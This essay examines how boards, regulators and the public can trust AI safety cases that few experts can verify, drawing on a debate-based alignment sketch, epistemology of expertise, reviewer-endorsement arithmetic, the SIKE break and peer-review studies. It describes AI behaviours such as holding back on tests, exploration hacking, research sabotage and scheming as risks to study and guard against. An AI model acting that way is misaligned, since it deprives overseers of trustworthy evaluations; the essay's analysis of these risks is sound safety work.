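# How outsiders come to accept AI safety cases that few specialists can check

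## What a safety case is and why few people can check one

A safety case is a document that argues from evidence, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have written them for decades about nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A safety case is meant to persuade someone who did not build the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition, which includes this aim in the phrase "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe.

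For frontier AI, the hard part is making the safety case "comprehensible". Some of the arguments draw on mathematics that few people know, and much of the evidence is confidential, so boards, regulators and the public mostly rely on someone else's word that the argument holds. Mathematicians and older safety-critical industries have dealt with versions of this problem for much longer, and their methods include referees, computer-checked proofs and independent assessors.

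### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that the developer wants the reader to believe. Evidence is a test result, a record or sometimes a proof. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and without it a test result doesn't support the claim. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, would invalidate a step of the argument or its conclusion. Safety engineers usually draw these parts as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

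In a small invented example, a developer wants to offer a model through its own website, and its top claim is that the model will not enable an unskilled person to break into a company's network. The attacker must get in, gain administrator control and then reach the valuable machines. An unskilled user cannot gain administrator control alone, so if the model cannot do it either, the attack fails. This leaves the narrower claim that the model cannot gain administrator control, which a test can address. The developer builds 20 practice networks, lets the model try each one ten times, and records no success in 200 attempts.

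Even a result of no successes in 200 attempts needs interpreting. If the attempts are independent, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model's true success rate is below about 1.5 per cent. If the ten attempts on each network tend to fail for the same reason, the developer effectively has only 20 observations, and the bound rises to about 14 per cent. Several defeaters could also undermine the safety case. The practice networks may have been harder than real ones, or the testers may have given the model worse tools than an attacker would. The model may have recognised the test and held back. The company may also update the model a month later. Each doubt needs its own evidence, and much of a reviewer's job is to think of doubts the developer missed.

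Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. British regulations of 1992 require them for offshore installations. They reached AI in 2024, when two groups of researchers proposed them for frontier models and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, started a research programme on them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. Google DeepMind has since used a safety case to argue that a model was unable to scheme, and Anthropic now publishes risk reports, in which it argues how large a given risk from its models is. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for the results they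 want. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such run on a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

### Expertise, access and labour

An outsider who wants to check a safety case faces three independent barriers. Few people understand the method, the developer keeps much of the evidence confidential, and a proper check takes months of work.

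*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by AISI researchers (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, May 2025), illustrates the shortage of expertise. The paper is about how a hypothetical AI company could show that a slightly superhuman model doing AI research is not sabotaging the work, for example by reporting false results. The model works in a sealed data centre, spends perhaps twelve hours on a question and returns something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre.

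People may be unable to judge such a paper directly, so the company trains the model through debate. One player, the prover, breaks an answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. A simulated human judge rules only on the last small claim the debate reaches, and the players' rewards depend on that ruling.

The safety case built on this has four main claims:

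- Training has brought both players close to their best possible play.
- When they play that well, the model is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps that fraction from growing.
- The setting is forgiving enough that so many errors cannot add up to a disaster.

To check whether good play leads to true answers, a reader needs some complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much work they take. Buhl and colleagues start from the theoretical result that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in a class called NEXP, provided that the debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and can cross-examine each other. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. NEXP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer could check a proof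 of "yes" in exponential time, where the work may double with every added symbol. For a question 100 symbols long, the square of the length is 10,000 steps, while two to the power of 100 is roughly 1 followed by 30 zeros. So a weak judge can, in principle, get correct answers to questions whose proofs are far too long for it to read.

Real models do not have unlimited computing power, so Buhl and colleagues ask for a weaker condition, that the estimator should need only a polynomial factor more computing than the prover. A reader has to know that "polynomial" limits how fast the amount of computing grows, but that the amount can still be very large. For example, the fifth power of 100 is ten billion.

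The reader must also understand how debate can fail. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither player could find with any realistic amount of computing, so a dishonest player can use one to avoid losing. The newer form of debate in the sketch is meant to make this a losing strategy, but it also assumes stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities the players assign must not change the final answer. Buhl and colleagues were not sure how to support that assumption and left its evidence box blank. If stability fails, the method gives no answer on the affected questions, which reduces its usefulness more than its safety.

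The claim about best play comes from game theory. Two players are in equilibrium when neither could gain by playing differently. The safety case needs training to reach a global equilibrium, but training can settle into a local one, where no small change helps but a large one would. There is little evidence that training reaches a global equilibrium. Computers can quickly find an equilibrium in simple games where one player moves first and every option fits in a table, but Buhl and colleagues note that debate is not such a game. A model might also avoid trying certain winning strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to rule this out reliably, and they call it a major gap.

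Even the argument for the forgiving setting relies on a formula. If the training objective is perfect, the total shortfall against an aligned system stays within a constant multiple of ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss any single decision can cause, k is the number of steps between rounds of retraining, and T is the total number of steps. Because √T grows more slowly than T (over 10,000 steps it is only 100), the limit on the average loss per step shrinks as use goes on. The reader has to notice how much this depends on the objective being perfect and on ρ being small, since the bound gives no reassurance where one decision could be catastrophic.

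Hardly anyone can assess all of this. A complexity theorist might verify a proof about the debate game but be unable to judge whether ordinary training ever finds the equilibrium, while an engineer might be able to judge the training but not the proof. Neither is the obvious person to determine how often human judges err systematically, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be among the most challenging parts of the case. They conclude that nobody could yet make a strong argument from the sketch, so it illustrates what readers of a finished case might have to assess but is not evidence that any existing model is safe.

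A reader who mastered the theory would still need access to the evidence. Part of the evidence in the sketch is a training record showing whether the gains had levelled off and whether the outputs looked roughly reasonable. For a real model, the developer would hold those records. Companies have commercial reasons to keep them private and some safety reasons too, since a full description of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and the terms illustrate what other outsiders lack. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors can receive saved versions of models from partway through training, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs.

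The same agreements show how much labour is involved. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, or up to 24 person-months if they do nothing else. They will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. A university researcher with the right knowledge and a signed confidentiality agreement would still need a similar amount of time, and would need it again for the next model.

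### Who has to accept a case

Inside the company, senior leaders and the board decide whether training continues and whether a model moves on to wider use. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, as 卜 describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team looks for holes in the case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report. This is a deliberate search for defeaters, though by an employee and not an outside reviewer. The training team has to answer the report, and the case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee such decisions.

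A regulator decides whether the developer has met its legal duties. Developers already write for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices line up with California's frontier AI act and the European Union's code of practice. An insurer would decide whether to cover the losses, and at what price. Members of the public decide individually whether to use the product and which politicians to support. Rival developers may also become readers. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports OpenAI's proposal of 30 November that developers across the industry should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, partly so that a cautious company does not fall behind. This arrangement would depend on each company believing what the others submit.

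A safety case is sound when its premises are true and its reasoning holds, and it is accepted when the people with the power to decide rely on it. A board can approve an unsound case, and safety engineers speak of "paper safety" when a case serves mainly to get approval. A regulator can also reject a sound case because nobody on its staff can follow it.

Accepting a safety case also requires a value judgement, because nearly every case leaves some risk. British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop once the cost of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Feakins and colleagues give the example of OpenAI and Apollo Research, who used a training method to cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Two readers could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether under 1% is good enough.

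### How a safety case differs from a proof

A mathematical proof is the standard example of a transferable argument, one that convinces a competent expert by its steps alone, without trust in its author. A safety case can include proofs. For example, Buhl and colleagues want a proof that the debate game approximates the far longer process it replaces, in which a judge would hear every possible argument and counterargument. But writing a safety case more clearly would not turn the whole case into a proof, because it is a different kind of argument.

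The premises of a safety case are empirical, so each is only probable. If the four main claims of the debate sketch each had an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 81 per cent. A proof loses no certainty this way, even over four hundred steps, as long as each step is valid. Separate arguments for the same conclusion can restore some of the lost confidence, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, but only to the extent that they are independent. Some of the evidence is also secret, so readers have to trust whoever has seen it.

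Unlike a proved theorem, a safety case stops being valid when the system or its surroundings change. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all related training runs as soon as a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case.

Reviewers of a safety case also have a deadline, because the company wants to train or release its next model, whereas mathematicians can leave a doubtful proof unsettled for years. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi points out that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. At that pace, several newer models would be out before a four-month review of one model ended. Asking for more time doesn't delay the next model unless the company has agreed to wait.

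### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that AI safety cases now differ greatly from the practice they borrow from. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because the test planes didn't crash. In their view, AI developers test a finished model, find nothing wrong and call it safe to deploy. A proper case would start before training and continue until the developer retires the system. It would cover choices such as which dangerous material to filter out of the training data, or whether a new design would hide the model's reasoning.

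They also criticize how the arguments are constructed. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. They add that none of the AI safety case work they cite had gone through formal peer review. If the complaint is right, it undermines the reason for using safety cases in AI at all. Advocates point to the method's record in nuclear power and aviation, but that record does not support their position if they adopt the name without the techniques.

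The complaint fits some of the work better than the rest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Davidsen Buhl and four others, already calls for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and counts design, training and fine-tuning as development. The debate sketch uses a training method as its central evidence, and Feakins and colleagues do not list it among the works they say neglect development. OpenAI's September guidelines have the opposite limitation, since they cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. By November the company was describing safety reviews from research to public release. That is closer to what the York group wants, though so far the only evidence for these reviews is the company's own account.

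A more basic reply is that AI developers know less than aircraft designers do. An engineer can calculate how a thicker spar changes the load at which a wing breaks, but there is no comparable calculation for how a change in the training data will alter a large model's behaviour in a new situation. Developers therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, since they expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI.

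Still, the reply does not justify leaving out the earlier stages. A record of why a developer chose one training method over another is evidence even if nobody can quantify its effect, and it becomes more valuable if models can recognise tests and behave well in them. But the York group's remedy would make outside checking harder. A case that covers a model's whole life is longer and draws on more internal records, so a reviewer would need wider access and more months of work.

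## How much an expert's endorsement should count

Most people who have to decide about a safety case will rely on an endorsement, a statement by a reviewer or other expert that the argument or its conclusion is sound. Philosophers have long asked how much such a statement should count for someone who cannot check the argument. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

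### When it is reasonable to defer

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can rationally believe something without having any evidence for it. Suppose A has studied a question and has good reasons for her answer, and B has good reasons to believe this about A. Hardwig thinks B can rationally accept A's answer even if B hasn't done the research, couldn't do it, and doesn't understand A's reasons. Otherwise people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each of them could check a smaller share of what it knew.

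When someone accepts a claim because an expert does, their evidence is about the expert and does nothing to establish the claim. If ten more people accept it for the same reason, the case for it is no stronger. A chain of such beliefs has to end with someone who has examined the evidence. If a board member trusts a regulator, the regulator trusts an assessor, and the assessor has read only the developer's summary of its own tests, then the board member is really trusting the developer.

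Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. The project set out to find and measure what turned out to be 47 events. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps 50 more, and one group then spent about 60 analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without possessing the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows them. The same would probably be true of a finished version of the debate-based safety case by Buhl and colleagues.

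Hardwig thinks laypeople may raise objections but should let the expert decide whether an objection is any good, even if it still seems good to them afterwards. They may refuse to defer if they have reason to think the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure from the field. Such suspicions matter less among experts, who can test a biased colleague's argument for themselves. When the experts are divided, as they are over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory, Hardwig thinks a layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing on non-rational grounds. A board that suspends belief about a safety case still has to decide whether to approve the model.

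In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman argues that a novice who cannot follow an expert's reasons may still have reasons for thinking that one expert is more reliable than another. He therefore thinks Hardwig's later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), goes too far in describing this kind of trust as at least partly blind.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. But the reader of a safety case may hear only one side, with only a handful of people able to present another, which weakens each kind of evidence.

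A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises, but she can watch how a dispute goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. This only works if somebody knows enough to raise the right objections. In a very small field, that person may not exist or may not have seen the evidence. The written record still helps a little, because anyone can notice gaps such as the evidence box that Buhl and colleagues left blank. Goldman also mentions quick and fluent answers as a sign of mastery, but warns that well-coached witnesses give those too.

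Goldman uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, to show when a second expert's agreement should count. It counts only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. If she would agree 80 per cent of the time in either case, her endorsement adds no support for a reader who has already heard his. Nor does the agreement of a guru's thousand followers if they believe whatever he believes. The second expert can meet this condition without starting from scratch. She can take the first expert's reasons, look for defeaters he never considered, and find that they fail. In a small field, however, the experts may have had the same teachers, and the reviewers of a safety case may all have worked from the same summary of the tests.

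Credentials and third-party appraisals also rest on agreement. Goldman points out that established experts certify people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider fundamental. If the methods have a gap, the newly certified expert probably has it too. In a tiny field, the people able to appraise a reviewer may be the other reviewers, so their appraisals add little independent evidence. A credential from a larger neighbouring field is more independent but less relevant. A prize in complexity theory, for example, is relevant to only part of the debate-based case.

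Interests are easier to investigate, because finding out who pays a reviewer takes no mathematics. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies with non-profit sponsors and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. This doesn't prove that money changed the conclusions, since companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. Either way, a favourable report is weak evidence if its source hardly ever produces unfavourable ones. Goldman worries more about bias across a whole field, such as a habit of overstating results to outsiders to attract funding. A reader can't detect that by comparing the field's experts with one another. Where a field has only a few specialists, all of them may have worked for a developer or built their careers on the method under review.

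Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place can see whether it happens, and someone who keeps predicting them correctly must know something. Safety reviewers rarely get such a clear result. If a reviewer approves ten models and no disaster follows, she may have judged all ten correctly, or the models may have been harmless for reasons nobody examined.

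Skill at one task may also not carry over to another. Kenny Easwaran, in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), repeats a friend's remark about a great logician whose conjectures kept turning out to be false but led to the right kind of work. Such a person would be a good guide to what is worth studying, but not to whether a particular claim is true. A developer could give a reviewer an artificial track record by planting flaws in a safety case and counting how many she finds, but this would only measure her skill at finding flaws that people already know how to plant.

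Goldman's own verdict on the novice/expert problem is mixed, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on it. Boards and regulators can't really do that, because refusing to rely on any expert would also be a decision about the model, and probably a badly informed one. So it is worth working out how much several endorsements should count together.

### What several favourable reviews are worth

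Suppose that an argument has a probability q of being flawed before anyone reviews it. If there is a flaw, each reviewer catches it with probability d, independently of the others. Sound arguments always pass. A flawed argument then gets past n reviewers with probability (1 − d)^n, and by Bayes' theorem the chance that an argument is flawed after n favourable reviews is

q(1 − d)^n / (q(1 − d)^n + 1 − q).

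As an illustration, if q is 0.3 and d is 0.5, then 2,400 of 8,000 arguments are flawed and 5,600 are sound. The first reviewer catches 1,200 of the flawed ones, the second catches 600 and the third catches 300. That leaves 300 flawed arguments among the 5,900 that passed every review, or about 5 per cent.

The calculation changes if the reviewers have a shared blind spot, meaning a kind of error that every available reviewer would miss because they share training, methods or information. If a flaw has probability c = 0.2 of falling in the blind spot, every reviewer will miss the flaw in 480 of the 2,400 flawed arguments. Three reviews reduce the other 1,920 to 240, so 720 flawed arguments get through alongside the 5,600 sound ones, and about 11 per cent of the endorsed arguments are flawed. In the formula, c + (1 − c)(1 − d)^n replaces (1 − d)^n in both places. Adding reviewers doesn't remove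 the 480, so the chance that an endorsed argument is flawed never falls below qc / (qc + 1 − q), or about 8 per cent.

| Favourable reviews | Chance of a flaw, no blind spot | Chance of a flaw, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 17.6% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 7.9% |

Reviewers with a blind spot catch fewer flaws overall, which explains part of the difference between the columns. But if they caught enough of the visible flaws that each still caught half of all flaws, three favourable reviews would leave about a 9 per cent chance of a flaw, so most of the difference comes from the reviewers missing the same things.

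This affects whom to ask next. After three reviews, a fourth specialist with the same training would lower the chance of a flaw from 11.4 to 9.7 per cent. Someone from another field who could catch half the flaws in the blind spot, but no others, would lower it to 7.9 per cent. Adding more specialists with the same training could bring the chance close to that figure but never down to it.

A layperson can only guess at these values, and the result is sensitive to them. For a long argument of a new kind, q might be 0.6, and three favourable reviews would then leave about a 16 per cent chance of a flaw, even without a blind spot. Real reviewers also reject some sound arguments. If they reject one in ten, the original 5 per cent chance of a flaw rises to about 7 per cent. If they reject sound arguments as often as flawed ones, their approval provides no information.

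Some flaws are also harder to find than others. Suppose that half are easy, and a reviewer catches each with probability 0.9, while half are hard, and a reviewer catches each with probability 0.1. Reviewers still catch half of all flaws on average, but three favourable reviews now leave a chance of about 13.5 per cent that the case is flawed. The first reviewer finds most of the easy flaws, and the later ones mostly miss the same hard flaws as the first. A blind spot is the extreme case, where the probability of catching the hard flaws is zero.

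Reviewers of a safety case may also divide the work. If three specialists each check a different third of the argument, only one of them can catch any given flaw. Their three endorsements then count as much as one review of the whole, which leaves the chance at nearly 18 per cent. The formula also assumes that the reader hears about every review, which may be false if the developer chooses the reviewers or decides which reports to publish.

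Even a correct result gives only the probability that the argument is flawed, and the system may be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed.

### The encryption scheme SIKE

SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key over a public line, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It used a protocol called SIDH, which dates from 2011. In 2021, Craig Costello wrote a paper titled *The case for SIKE: a decade of the supersingular isogeny problem* (cited in *The Castryck-Decru Attack on SIDH*, 2022). On 5 July 2022, SIKE advanced to the fourth round of the US standards agency NIST's selection of such methods. On 30 July, 25 days later, two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium posted a paper that broke it.

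SIDH relies on elliptic curves, which have a rule for adding any two of their points. An isogeny is a map from one curve to another that respects this addition. The two parties, Alice and Bob, start from the same public curve. Each applies a secret isogeny and publishes the curve it leads to. As far as anyone knows, working out the isogeny from the two curves alone is very hard. But Alice and Bob need more than the curves to compute a shared key, so each also publishes where their secret isogeny sends certain agreed points.

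Castryck and Decru's attack, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, depends on those extra points. The attacker guesses a small piece of Bob's isogeny, then tests the guess by gluing two elliptic curves into a two-dimensional object and following a chain of further isogenies. A theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997 implies that the object at the end of the chain splits into two elliptic curves if the guess is right. This should almost never happen if the guess is wrong, so the attacker can recover Bob's key one digit at a time.

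For SIKEp434, the version meant to meet NIST's lowest security level, the best general attack previously known would have taken on the order of 10^32 steps. Castryck and Decru's new attack needs roughly 300 tests in its basic form. They recovered a SIKEp434 key in about 62 minutes on a single processor core, and a key for the version at the highest security level in less than 21 hours.

Anyone who had counted each year of failed attacks as another favourable review would have been very confident in SIKE by July 2022. Kani's theorem had been in print for 14 years when SIDH appeared, so the information was available to specialists. This looks like a shared blind spot, but it could also have been a hard flaw that each specialist had a small chance of finding, and we can't tell which from one case. The weak point was also partly known, because other researchers had already used the extra points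 to attack versions of SIDH with unbalanced parameters. Castryck and Decru (2023) listed those attacks among earlier results in a conference talk on their paper.

A second team found a similar attack at about the same time. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* describes this as an independent discovery, but a footnote says that one team member, Luciano Maino, had worked with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project that used similar ideas. So even these two discoveries were not fully independent.

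The years of failed attacks also supported a slightly different claim from the one users relied on. The title of Costello's paper refers to the general problem of finding an isogeny between two curves. The new attack used extra information that SIDH reveals, and it did not solve the general problem. Reviewers of a safety case could make a similar mistake if they endorsed a safeguard in general and the developer then added something to it that none of them had examined.

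Castryck and Decru released the code for their attack on SIDH, so nobody had to take an expert's word that it worked. Someone who understood none of the geometry could watch a computer recover the key. By 8 August, Giacomo Pope's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* (2022) had described a version for another mathematics program. If an argument that an AI model will not sabotage research has a flaw, there might be no similar way to demonstrate it, other than the sabotage itself.

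### Arguments that need no endorsement

Within their own specialities, mathematicians try not to depend on endorsements at all. Easwaran explains this using a kind of evidence they refuse to accept as proof, such as the result of a Miller-Rabin test. The test checks whether a large number is prime by picking smaller numbers at random and doing a quick calculation with each. A prime always passes. If the large number is not prime, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers would reveal this, so the chance that it passes ten of these calculations is less than one in a million.

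The arithmetic is the same as for favourable reviews, with d at 0.75 or more. But Rabin proved this bound, and the random choice makes the rounds independent. Nobody can claim a proven value of d or independence for a panel of reviewers.

Mathematicians still do not accept a passed test as a proof, although they do accept very long proofs that are more likely to contain a mistake. The philosopher Don Fallis argued that they have no good reason for this. Easwaran replies that a passed test, unlike an ordinary proof, is not transferable, because the reader of a Miller-Rabin result has to trust that the author picked the numbers at random. Even for a number that is not prime, someone could often find a hundred smaller numbers that fail to reveal it. The reader could run the test again with her own numbers, but Easwaran regards that as new evidence and not the same argument. Jackson (2009), in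 *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, disputes parts of Easwaran's definition of transferability and argues that randomized arguments are transferable under any suitable definition.

Transferability mainly benefits the community. If every step is public, later mathematicians with stricter standards can go back and find old mistakes. They can't do that with an endorsement, because they have only the endorser's word.

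Even in mathematics, this has limits. The classification of the finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, fills around 10,000 pages by dozens of authors, and no one person has been able to follow all of it. A transferable proof can also convince every expert and still be wrong if they all reason badly in the same way. Easwaran suggests that this arguably happened for a time in early nineteenth-century analysis, the theory behind calculus.

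Reading a report of an experiment isn't enough to verify its results, because the reader has to trust that the scientists did what they reported. Scientists make up for this by describing their methods so that others can repeat the work. Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests, which outsiders can't repeat without access to the model. But a developer could still publish the reasoning that connects its claims and ask outsiders to trust only the test results. People from other fields could then check the reasoning, and some of them might find a flaw that all the specialists had missed.

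## What refereeing catches and what it misses

Feakins and colleagues complained that the AI safety case work they cite lacks formal peer review. Peer review, or refereeing, is the check a journal makes before deciding whether to publish a paper, and outsiders often take it as a sign that a result is correct. How much it would add to a safety case depends on what referees do and how many mistakes they find.

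### From submission to decision

An editor first decides whether a manuscript is worth a referee's time, and often rejects it at this stage. In *Peer review*, Smith (2006) reports that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), which he ran for 13 years, rejected 60 per cent of papers without sending them out. For the remaining papers, the editor picks the referees, usually two or three people who know the subject. Smith caricatures this as a system in which the editor sends the paper to two friends and asks a third if the first two disagree, but he says he has seen systems not far from it.

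NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, does something similar on a bigger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how it handled 9,122 submissions in 2021 with more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers. Nearly every paper had at least three reviews. An area chair recommends reviewers for each paper in a batch, runs their discussions and proposes decisions. Authors can reply to the reviews, and the program chairs make the final decisions.

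NeurIPS reviewers comment on a paper's originality, quality, clarity and significance, score it from 1 to 10, and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Only reviewers who choose 5 for confidence state that they checked the mathematics and other details carefully. Those who choose 3, "fairly confident", state that they did not. A reviewer can therefore recommend a paper while stating that they did not check its proofs.

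Smith thinks a review can range from "The paper looks all right to me" to a full reanalysis of the raw data, which he calls vanishingly rare. The BMJ reserved the right to ask authors for their data, but when it asked once or twice, it found that checking the data was difficult, slow and expensive. In one trial at the journal, reviewers spent a little under two hours on each paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

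Referees only advise, and the editor decides whether to accept the paper, reject it or ask for changes. At a traditional journal, the authors usually see the reports without the referees' names. Readers don't see the reports, so they cannot find out whether the referees checked every step or gave up halfway. Some journals and conferences are more open. The BMJ began telling authors who had reviewed their papers, although a trial had found that this did not change the quality of the reviews. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers but keeps those of rejected papers private unless the authors agree to release them.

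### What acceptance certifies

When a journal accepts a paper, a few people chosen by the editor have found it interesting and plausible, and the editor knows of no serious error left in it, but nobody has necessarily verified the whole argument. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. It was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

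In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis use this example to argue that publication is an early stage in how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician first explains the proof to colleagues, and is wise to reconsider it if they are unimpressed. The mathematician then circulates a draft, and referees read a polished version. After publication, readers restate the proof in their own terms, look for other proofs and try to generalise it. Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of one law in number theory, and there are now more than fifty. Other mathematicians use the theorem in larger proofs, and they trust it more if it never leads to a contradiction. Engineers likewise trust the equations for stress partly because bridges stay up.

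Most results never get this treatment. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everyone ignores. The referees may be the last people to look closely at those theorems.

A safety case is likely to be in the same position. It concerns one model in one setting, so few people have a reason to build on it, and it may be out of date within months, once the next model arrives. The obvious way to test it in use is to deploy the model, but the case was supposed to justify deployment beforehand. A general method that several developers share, such as debate, would be more likely to attract critics than any single case that applies it.

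De Millo and colleagues thought that attempts to prove computer programs correct would fail, because nobody would want to read, discuss or reuse the long formal verifications. In a *Letter to the Editor* of the same journal, Leslie Lamport disputed their conclusions about verification. He later wrote that they had compared an engineering approach that used no verification with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in. But their point that long documents go unread applies to any long technical argument, including one in plain English.

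### Planted errors

The simplest way to measure what referees catch is to send them a paper with known mistakes in it. For *Effect on the quality of peer review*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Nobody found more than five, and 16 per cent found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number found.

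Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test on 607 BMJ reviewers. They sent each reviewer three papers, each containing nine major errors of method and five minor ones. On average the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers between papers helped only slightly. The error they noticed most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60 per cent of those who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the others.

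These counts probably understate what the reviewers noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, took part in the BMJ's eight-error experiment without knowing it. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls listing three fatal flaws and saying that the paper would probably never be publishable. She offered to look for more flaws if the journal wanted, but it never asked. Her review was adequate for judging the paper, yet it scored three out of eight in the error count.

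Her objection is strongest when a paper is full of mistakes, since a reviewer then needs to find only one or two to reject it. But if a mostly sound argument has a single fatal flaw, the reviewer has to find that particular one. If each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of finding it, roughly the average in these trials, three favourable reviews reduce a 30 per cent prior chance of a flaw to about 13 per cent. In the earlier example, where the detection rate was 50 per cent, they reduced it to 5 per cent.

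I would not apply the 30 per cent figure to a specialist who spends months on a proof. The reviewers in these trials spent a couple of hours each on short medical papers, with errors that a good methods textbook covers. Their task was closer to checking the test results in a safety case than to checking its theory. An evaluation report on a model is much like a clinical trial report, with choices about sampling, comparison groups and exclusions that can go wrong in familiar ways.

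### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how far its reviewers agree. In 2014 the program chairs picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions and had two separate committees judge each one, as they explain in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 without telling the reviewers, and analyzed 882 papers.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
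|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |

If NeurIPS had run its review process again, about half of the list of accepted papers would have been different. The reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. In 2021, two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 of the papers they both reviewed, even though each committee was unanimous.

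Much of this disagreement was about taste. When area chairs of papers with split decisions later saw the other committee's reviews, they answered 48 per cent of the time that the paper was borderline. NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions, so reviewers have to judge how interesting a paper is relative to others, as well as whether it is correct. A regulator has no such quota, so this part of the result doesn't transfer well to safety cases.

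The disagreements over errors are more relevant. In some cases one committee found a wrong proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. Four papers that one committee had accepted were eventually rejected because of a flaw the program chairs considered fatal. In two more cases both committees knew about a problem but disagreed about whether it was fatal. Four out of 203 split decisions is a small number, but it includes only errors that one of the committees found. Two committees can also agree because they share a blind spot, which this design cannot detect.

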